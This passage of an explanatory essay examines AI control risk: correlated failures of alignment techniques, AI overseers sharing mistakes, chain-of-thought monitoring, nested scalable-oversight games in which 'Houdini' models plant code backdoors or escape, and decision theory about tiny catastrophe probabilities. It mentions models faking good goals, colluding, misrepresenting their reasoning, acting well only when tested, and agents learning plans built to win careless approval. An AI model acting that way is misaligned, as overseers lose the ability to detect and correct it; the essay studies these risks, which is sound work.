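- *AI feedback* replaces some or all of those judgements with another model's, guided by written rules.
- *Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
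- *Debate* trains models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, whose combined work then trains a stronger AI.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

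They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Their discussion gives roughly this picture:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers refuse to pay for a costly technique | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, iterated amplification, representation engineering |
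| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging work is nearly as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI |

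They left two cases open: whether debate would cost too much, and whether Scientist AI would be vulnerable to collusion.

In Dung and Mai's analysis, the cheap techniques share the most failure conditions. Every condition that could make human feedback fail could also make AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail, so a developer who adds those two gains no protection against those conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process that all three techniques use and to their shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid several of these problems, but companies racing each other have little reason to accept the cost.

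Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining debate with representation engineering, because most of the failure modes of each don't affect the other. But they say dangerous generalisation threatens both, so both could still fail for the same reason. They also knew of no demonstration of debate in a state-of-the-art general-purpose system.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain". It is based on reasoning from the literature, and it records whether a technique might fail under some condition, but not how often the condition arises or how often the technique would then fail. It also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other measures meant to limit harm from a badly trained system. Dung and Mai consider these measures promising additions because they work so differently from training techniques. The analysis gives some reason to doubt that popular training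 techniques fail independently, but it cannot establish whether the floor on their combined failure rate is 1% or one in a billion.

### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers have measured such overlaps by comparing versions of a program that separate teams wrote. Running all the versions and taking a majority vote is called N-version programming. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts help because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this success does not automatically carry over to design mistakes. Butler and Finelli also thought the informal arguments were too weak to justify assuming that the versions fail independently.

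*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption at failure rates high enough to measure. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a simple anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time.

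At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software-engineering blog. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

Some programs failed together because students had misunderstood the same geometry. If three points lie on a straight line, the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Studying at the same university did not explain the shared failures, because programs from the two universities often failed together. Knight and Leveson did not blame the instructions either, which they had carefully corrected after an earlier experiment.

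Knight and Leveson warned that redundancy may provide less reliability than it would if failures were independent, but they did not conclude that it is useless. They also cautioned that their result came from one small program. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

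Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The researchers used 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agent systems did not prevent shared failures. Among 158 pairs of programs built by different systems, for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was again in geometry, this time in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points.

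Voting still cut the average number of failed tests by about two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. That is also the number of joint failures the researchers counted within each of the three languages, so voting seems to have removed the unusual mistakes and left the shared one.

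Other programming tasks show a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

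### AI systems that check each other

Companies also use AI models to check other models' work, and shared mistakes could directly weaken this safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. If this continues, AI overseers will increasingly make the same mistakes as the systems they check, while people come to depend more on AI oversight.

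Some measurements probably exaggerate how much models share the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. But two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors, because they would miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction. A high correlation can therefore reflect events that were hard to predict as well as flaws the models share.

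Requiring several checks limits reliance on any single judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that people accept a model's answer only after it passes several checks, each with a known upper limit on the chance of letting a false claim through. Multiplying those limits gives a valid overall limit only if passing one check doesn't make a false claim more likely to pass the next.

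All these experiments measure unintended failures. In the coding experiment, a shared fault did damage on only a few hundred of a million inputs. A hostile system that knew of such a fault could trigger it deliberately, so the average failure rate would be a poor guide to the risk from that system.

### Chains of oversight

Layered safeguards succeed if any one of them works, but some safety plans succeed only if every step works. Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning is one such plan. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes it as a chain from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and then to the monitor, continuing to its actions if the model is an AI agent. If the written reasoning misrepresents the computation, even a monitor that reads it perfectly will miss the problem.

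If a chain has ten independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Each step would need to be about 99.9% reliable for the chain to be 99% reliable. Correlation between steps makes a chain more reliable, although it makes layered safeguards less reliable. If all ten steps always worked or failed together, the chain would work 90% of the time.

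Scalable oversight means using weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise stronger AI systems. In the nested version, a trusted AI supervises a somewhat stronger one, and once people trust the stronger AI, it supervises the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often this would succeed.

They modelled each step as a game between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

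p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%, and one rated 400 points above wins about 91%.

Skill in a game can differ from general ability, so the researchers fitted lines relating the two, separately for Guards and Houdinis. They allowed the lines to be flat at both ends because a model below some level of ability cannot play at all, and above some level more ability stops helping, as it does for perfect players of noughts and crosses.

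All the steps have to succeed, because nobody could rely on an AI that had escaped oversight to supervise a stronger one. The overall chance is therefore the product of the chances at each step:

p(overall) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding a step narrows the capability gap at each step but creates another opportunity to fail. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, and every point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If Guards have a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps succeed 58% of the time, three 56% and four 52%, so two is best. If neither side has an advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two only 6%. Under these assumptions, intermediate overseers can help only if the game favours Guards when both players are equally capable.

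### What the oversight games found

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, then used the fitted lines to calculate how nested oversight would do with the best number of steps. For a final system 400 points of general ability above the first Guard, they obtained:

| Game | The Guard's task | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
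| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances generally fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests, judges improved as their general ability rose, while debaters became no better at winning.

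In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the Guards because more capable models were better at producing faults that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect, so this advantage is less worrying than it might seem.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often real oversight would fail. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so no game in the experiment involved a 400-point gap. The researchers assumed that their lines stayed straight beyond the data. They also tested only single steps and calculated the results for several, although errors in real oversight might carry over from one step to the next.

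The experiments date from early 2025, and later systems have far surpassed the strongest model tested, a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the models to play adversaries, and describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answers they prefer, so it may reflect style as well as intelligence.

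*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows, and that stronger debaters make AI judges only modestly more accurate. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like these in production. There is therefore no operating record of how such a chain performs.

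Nested oversight might also rely on AI systems for some of the safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that debate and related methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten AI-written studies agree that a new system is safe but all contain the same mistake, they provide little more evidence than one study would. The shared-cause problem can therefore arise within a single step of the chain, when people decide whether to trust the next system.

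### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues propose that researchers estimate the "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. They name it after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal, Compton supported the test because he and his colleagues put the chance at less than 3 in 100,000.

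Sources give different figures for Compton's calculation. He discussed it with the writer Pearl Buck in a 1959 interview, according to News Sniffer's copy of a *Guardian* report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua repeats the *Guardian*'s figure of slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about 90 times smaller than the paper's. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the paper's figure implies about 70,000 expected deaths and the *Guardian*'s fewer than 800.

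Whatever the number was, the physicists could work from known facts about nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of their games could supply an estimate. Max Tegmark, a co-author, reported a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to the *Guardian* report. The calculated failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames are also about 90%, but the rate for Debate is 48%. Such an estimate depends heavily on which game, if any, resembles the real problem.

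### The half-life of control

The Compton constant covers one attempt to control a superintelligence. If developers make such attempts repeatedly, each is another opportunity to fail. Call the chance of failure at each attempt p and the time between attempts τ, and suppose that any failure is permanent. People keep control through the first attempt with probability 1 − p, through the second with probability (1 − p)², and so on. After time t there have been t/τ attempts, so the chance that people still have control is:

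P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

The half-life of control is the time at which this chance reaches one half. Setting P(t) to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives:

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

For small risks, the half-life is close to 0.69τ/p. A 1% monthly risk gives a half-life of about 69 months, or less than six years. A 0.1% monthly risk gives about 58 years. The yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 in the opening example gives about 6,900 years, but it still adds up to a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century.

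Developers can extend the half-life by lowering the risk of each attempt or by making attempts less often. Under the formula, doubling the time between attempts doubles the half-life. But if the risk comes from each month of operation instead of each new system, releasing new systems less often will not help by itself.

If each attempt carries the same risk p of losing control, and the attempts are independent, the chance of keeping control eventually falls towards zero, however small p is. The risk analyst Nassim Taleb makes a similar point about repeated exposure to ruin.

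Independence is doubtful because systems built with the same method may all be safe or all be dangerous. Suppose the method is equally likely to be completely sound or to carry a 2% monthly risk. The risk in the first month is 1%, as in the earlier example, but the chance that people still have control after 20 years is about 50%, compared with 9% if the risk were 1% every month. Each month without a failure makes it more likely that the method is sound, though this evidence would be much weaker if the system were waiting for an opportunity to take control.

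### Risks that fall over time

The risk might also fall as developers learn, and if it falls fast enough, repeated exposure does not make eventual failure certain. For example, a monthly risk that starts at 1% and halves every month adds up to just under 2% over all time.

This reply holds only if the risk falls quickly. The table shows the chance of ever losing control when the monthly risk starts at 1%.

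| How the monthly risk changes | Chance of ever losing control |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | Approaches 100% |
| Falls by 1% of its current value each month | 63% |
| Falls by 10% of its current value each month | 9.5% |
| Halves each month | Just under 2% |

Failure can be mathematically certain in the long run even if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 1% in the first month, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of failure would take about 10^30 months to reach one half, far longer than the age of the universe. The practical question is how much risk accumulates over the period people care about, which is separate from whether the total would ever reach 100%.

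Halving the risk every month is a very demanding assumption, because it requires a thousandfold improvement in ten months. If the perfection barrier that Cappelen and colleagues describe is real, each improvement will be harder than the last. The systems may also become harder to supervise, so the same safeguards could provide less protection each year.

The overseers might get worse too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could happen even if no developer intended it. A tired or inattentive person approves an AI agent's plan because the explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as success when training the agent, the agent learns to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. People then examine the plans less carefully, and the training signal gets worse again. Developers could interrupt this cycle by checking approvals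 against what the agents did, but if they looked only at approval rates, the agents would seem to be improving while the risk rose.

Shared causes of failure could also stop the risk from falling. Developers might steadily fix the flaws they find in individual safeguards but leave one that affects every safeguard. If that flaw kept the risk at 0.1% a month, the half-life of control would be about 58 years, however quickly developers fixed the others.

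## Whether very small probabilities should decide

If we multiply losses by probabilities, a 1 in 8 million chance of 8 billion deaths is exactly as bad as 1,000 certain deaths. Someone can accept every figure and still refuse to decide this way. Refusing looks more reasonable as the probability shrinks, but every rule that permits it has drawbacks.

### Fat tails

Adult height has a thin tail. Nobody is twice as tall as average, so leaving out the tallest person in a million hardly changes the average. By contrast, a few of the largest wars account for a large share of all war deaths.

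How much the tail matters depends on how quickly disasters become rarer with size. Suppose we sort them into bands by death toll: 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on.

| Disasters ten times as large are | Each band's contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | A tenth of the previous band's |
| 10 times rarer | The same as the previous band's |
| 5 times rarer | Twice the previous band's |

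In the last row, if the worst disaster kills 10 billion people, the top band contributes about half of all expected deaths. If disasters have no maximum size, the expected loss in the last two rows is infinite. All three rows describe fat tails, so a fat tail does not guarantee that the most extreme disasters dominate the expected loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A fat tail can come from ignorance alone, as the economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee their descendants one small extra unit of it, when climate change might leave those descendants very poor. With today's consumption set at 1 and future consumption written as C, the answer per unit is:

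E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here β discounts the future, η measures risk aversion, and E is the average over all possible futures. The proof of the theorem has four steps.

1. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit is worth to them. If η is 2, it is worth 4 times as much at half of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much at 1% of it.
2. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a bell curve whose spread everyone knows. Terrible outcomes are then so rare that E[M] is finite.
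3. In reality people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that might be correct turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail.
4. Further into that tail, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially while the probability falls only as a power. The exponential always wins eventually, so E[M] is infinite, however many observations there are.

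The third step is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a fall of at least 6 units is then about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the spread is 3. Someone who used the average spread of 2 would put the chance at 0.13%. For a fall of 12 units, the two methods differ by a factor of about 16,000. (Two possible spreads are not enough to make the tail fat in the strict sense. That requires spreads with no upper limit.)

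Weitzman does not think people should pay an infinite price. He makes the price finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation dies, and linking it to how much people would pay to avoid that. But the result depends heavily on this minimum, which nobody knows. If η is 2, lowering the minimum from 1% of today's consumption to 0.1% multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption at that level by 100.

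The mechanism seems to fit superintelligence even better than climate change, because climate scientists have ice cores and temperature records, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. But the theorem also requires that the possible loss have no known limit, and the lack of observations does not establish that.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) defines tail dominance by how much a decision changes as analysts include rarer and rarer events. Its example is a rule about how far from a fault line people must build. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might give a distance of 100 metres. If planning for the worst in 1,000 or 10,000 years hardly changes that distance, the tail is irrelevant. Under weak tail dominance, the distance changes a lot but eventually settles. Under strong tail dominance,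 it keeps growing, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, so no best distance exists. The dismal theorem describes the strong kind. The opening example, in which catastrophe accounts for 99.9% of expected deaths, is at most a weak case, because nothing in it is worse than 8 billion deaths.

Nordhaus has several objections to the theorem:

- It assumes that utility, the measure of how good an outcome is, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If deflecting a killer asteroid cost $10 trillion, people would then have to pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.
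- Physics or past data may limit the uncertain quantity. He thinks ancient climate records rule out more than about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which is enough to remove the infinity.
- Real disasters do not seem to have a fat enough tail. He examined output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that declines of more than half occurred in 1.1% of cases. With a tail exponent of 3, roughly in line with his estimates, the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.
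- The theorem contains no policy. If asteroids posed an infinite expected loss but nothing could stop the worst of them, those asteroids would be irrelevant to the choice of policy.

The historical data are weak evidence about extinction, since every country in them had survivors to compile the statistics. The objection about policy is much stronger and applies directly to AI, because a large expected loss is a reason to act only if some action reduces it. Soares made the same argument about the Asilomar principle.

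Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that limiting utility or cutting off the tail removes the infinity. But he argues that what people should then pay depends on obscure details of where and how the analyst sets the limit or cutoff. He compares the problem to the Cuban missile crisis, when people were right to worry about a nuclear war that probably would not happen, and whose probability nobody could calculate. He also denies that his argument supports "super-radical" measures.

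Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the dispute and mostly sided with Weitzman on the mathematics. He found that the expected loss could still be infinite after he added a policy choice to the model. With one standard assumption about climate damage and a particular fat-tailed forecast of warming, a risk aversion of only 1.5 was enough, provided that no policy thinned the tail. He accepted the objection to unlimited utility, because other reasonable utility functions keep the loss finite. Society then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Combining everyone's answers may not help, because Millner showed that society's loss can be unlimited even if each person's is limited, and that the few most risk-averse people can determine the total.

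### A large but finite loss

If extinction is a finite loss, ordinary arithmetic works again. Weitzman's complaint still partly applies, because the break-even chance depends on how many lives the loss includes. Bostrom calculated in a 2013 paper that 10^16 people would live if the Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years and each lived for a century. Counting them all reduces the break-even chance in the opening example from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 10 trillion.

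The philosopher David Thorstad argues that estimates like this are far too high because they leave out later risks. Humanity might survive AI this century and die of something else in the next. In his simplest model, each century is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The value at stake is then v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the benefit is:

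f × r × v/r = f × v

In this model, halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation. A high risk of extinction is therefore no reason to think prevention is astronomically valuable, though people who think extinction is likely often treat it as one.

The reply is that the danger may be temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and then drops to 1 in 10,000 a century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 200v instead of 0.1v. Some people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to bring about this drop. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown such a safe period is coming, and it would have to be very safe for a very long time.

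| What the loss includes | Lives lost | Break-even yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| Future people too, if extinction risk stays at 1 in 10,000 a year | About 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Future people too, for a billion years | 10^16 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The middle row assumes 10 billion lives a century. Even a small constant risk removes 99.99% of Bostrom's total. Thorstad's challenge therefore matters a great deal for arguments that depend on the last row and very little for those that rely on the first.

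### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky described the best-known problem with tiny probabilities in a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people if his victim refuses. He is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that multiplying it by any ordinary small probability still gives an enormous expected loss, so it seems that the victim should pay.

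Bostrom turned this into a dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*, in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a far larger reward. Pascal does not believe him. The mugger asks how likely Pascal thinks he is to keep his word, then raises the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. If Pascal says 1 in 10^20, a reward worth 10^25 times the contents of the wallet is more than enough.

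One reply is that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested that very few people could ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should be correspondingly doubtful. If the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, a larger promise gives the victim no more reason to pay. Another reply, similar to the one Ord and colleagues gave about dropping a pencil, is that some other stranger might kill just as many people if the victim does pay, and there is no reason to think one story more likely than the other.

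Neither reply applies easily to AI. People can investigate the reasons for fearing a loss of control, such as systems that behave well only when they recognise a test, and those reasons do not come from the person asking for money. The mugging is still a problem for anyone who says that the size of the loss settles the matter even if the chance is only one in a trillion.

### The case for fanaticism

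Paying the mugger looks absurd, but some philosophers defend the principle behind it, which is called fanaticism. This is the view that any sure benefit is worse than any nonzero chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite prize. The same reasoning applies to avoiding losses. *Summary*, Harris's outline of one such defence, gives the example of a £1,500 donation. The money could buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or it could support a project to simulate human brains. Such a simulation is probably physically impossible, but it might let valuable life continue indefinitely.

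Harris outlines the defence in Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2020), which accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse. Anyone who rejects it must turn down trades that look obviously good. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let a tiny difference in probability matter absurdly much. Their choices may depend on events they cannot affect, and they may have to ignore what they know they would choose if they learned more.

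The point about unaffected events is the oddest. If each additional happy life adds less value the more happiness history already contains, a donor choosing between two charities today might need to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of only 99.9%. That seems well worth accepting, and so does each later exchange, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. The person has almost certainly given up the extra year for nothing, though each exchange looked like an improvement.

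Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept one of three unpleasant results:

- Under a *reckless* theory, people should make all the exchanges, and give up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain.
- Under a *timid* theory, people may refuse at some point, and pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
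- Under a *non-transitive* theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

In everyday life people avoid both extremes. *Summary*, Francis's guide to the paradox, describes someone who runs out of toilet paper because they won't risk being hit by a car on the way to the shops, and someone who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark because their lottery ticket might win tomorrow. Common sense rejects both choices, but the paradox shows that no general rule can agree with common sense in every case.

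### The cost of each way out

Limiting utility stops the mugger, because no promise can be worth more than the maximum. It also makes people timid near that maximum. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the world has already reached 0.999999. No improvement, however vast, could then justify a 2 in a million risk of falling to zero. A lower limit on utility creates the opposite problem. If the death of half of humanity already brings utility close to its minimum, killing the other half barely reduces it further.

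Another approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the same as the yearly chance of catastrophe in the opening example. The threshold is hard to choose, and the result also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and a superintelligence could escape control in 100 different ways, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million. Someone who considers each way separately would ignore them all, even though together they add up to a chance of 1 in 20,000, which is well above the threshold.

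The same problem arises with time. A yearly risk of 1 in 2 million is below the threshold, but over a thousand years it adds up to about 1 in 2,000. Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to the total risk over the whole period they care about, not to separate years or scenarios. Even then, ignoring small probabilities may change less than people expect. According to the *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, doing so protects people from the mugger, but Kosonen argues that it does not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

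Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in every case, but he does not conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. He suggests that people might have incomplete preferences, ranking neither the sure benefit nor the remote chance as better. This may be the most believable position, though it gives no guidance to a government that has to choose.

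### How likely people think an AI catastrophe is

These puzzles bear on AI only if the probability is tiny, and few of the people who have estimated it think so. In the largest survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and gave different groups different versions of the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest.

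| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| 655 AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% (median) |
| 661 AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
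| Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% (median) |
| 42 community members | Out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, if anyone invents artificial general intelligence | 23.2% (average) |

The answers are not very stable. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, so the third estimate should be no higher than the first, but it is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, though the wording probably mattered too. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and Bates's respondents came from communities where concern about AI is common. All the answers predate the models and incidents of 2026. More recent figures from individuals, such as Hubinger's, tend to be higher, but people who volunteer a number in public are not a random sample.

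Even the superforecasters' figure is not tiny by the standards of the opening example. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 400 times the break-even chance counting only people alive today. To deny that the tail dominates, a sceptic has to put the chance far lower than the typical superforecaster does.

The five-step argument, however, concerns the risk that remains after careful developers have done their best. These surveys do not measure that risk, because respondents could also have been thinking of reckless companies, terrorists or war. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 5% because they expect safeguards to be careless, yet think the chance would be very small if safeguards were careful.

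### Four ways to survive

Breaking the question into parts may give a more considered estimate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

1. Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful systems have goals that leave people alone.
4. People can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do not.

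Disaster happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Because each of these later chances is conditional on the earlier failures, the calculation does not assume that the four are independent.

| View | Chances that each story succeeds, in order | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
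| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about goals | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's result is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although the two differ by only a factor of nine at each step. Cappelen and colleagues think the problems with each story rule out strong optimism and put the risk at 5% or more. Someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75%, if the first two fail, to keep the risk below 5%.

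That usefully challenges a vague optimist, but the figures are illustrations and depend on how finely one divides the future. If someone listed ten ways to survive and gave each an even chance of working, the risk of disaster would be about 1 in 1,000. The definition of disaster is also broad, including near-extinction and a permanent loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. Spread over 2,000 years, the moderate optimist's 6.25% is roughly 1 in 31,000 a year, and the strong optimist's 0.01% is 1 in 20 million a year, below the break-even chance of 1 in 8 million. Strong optimism would therefore defeat the argument for tail dominance if only people alive today counted. However, the risk would probably not be spread evenly, and most of it might fall in the first few decades.

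### What an average can hide

Bates used his survey to argue that averages make the risk look too high. His model has six steps to catastrophe, including that people have strong incentives to build powerful AI, that it is difficult to give the AI acceptable goals, and that the AI grows until it disempowers nearly everyone. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. He then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, and for each one he picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers.

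The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. One very low answer makes the whole product small, because the answers at the other steps cannot exceed 100% and so cannot make up for it. A minority of pessimistic worlds therefore raises the average well above the risk in most of them. Bates prefers the geometric mean, which gives extremely high values much less weight and comes to 1.6%.

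The observation about the minority is correct, but 1.6% is the wrong number for calculating expected loss. If a fair coin decides whether the risk is 20% or 0.002%, the chance of catastrophe before anyone sees the result is the ordinary average, about 10%. The geometric mean is 0.2%, and anyone who offered bets at those odds would lose money on average. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to confident optimists. A single answer of 0% would have made it zero, and Bates changed such answers to 1% before he ran the simulation.

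His result is more useful for deciding what to research. If the true risk is either very low or very high, learning which would be very valuable. He suggests studying whether people could contain a misbehaving system, because the answers to that question best separated his dangerous worlds from his safe ones. He also says that most measures that were worth taking before his analysis would still be worth taking at a risk of 1.6%.

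### From 5% to one in a billion

Most of the philosophical objections depend on how small the chance is. The table compares a 5% chance of killing everyone alive with a one-in-a-billion chance.

| Objection | At 5% | At one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the risk is like paying Pascal's mugger | Weak: people insure against far less likely losses | Strong, especially if the case relies on future generations |
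| People should ignore very small probabilities | Fails at any plausible threshold | Succeeds at many thresholds |
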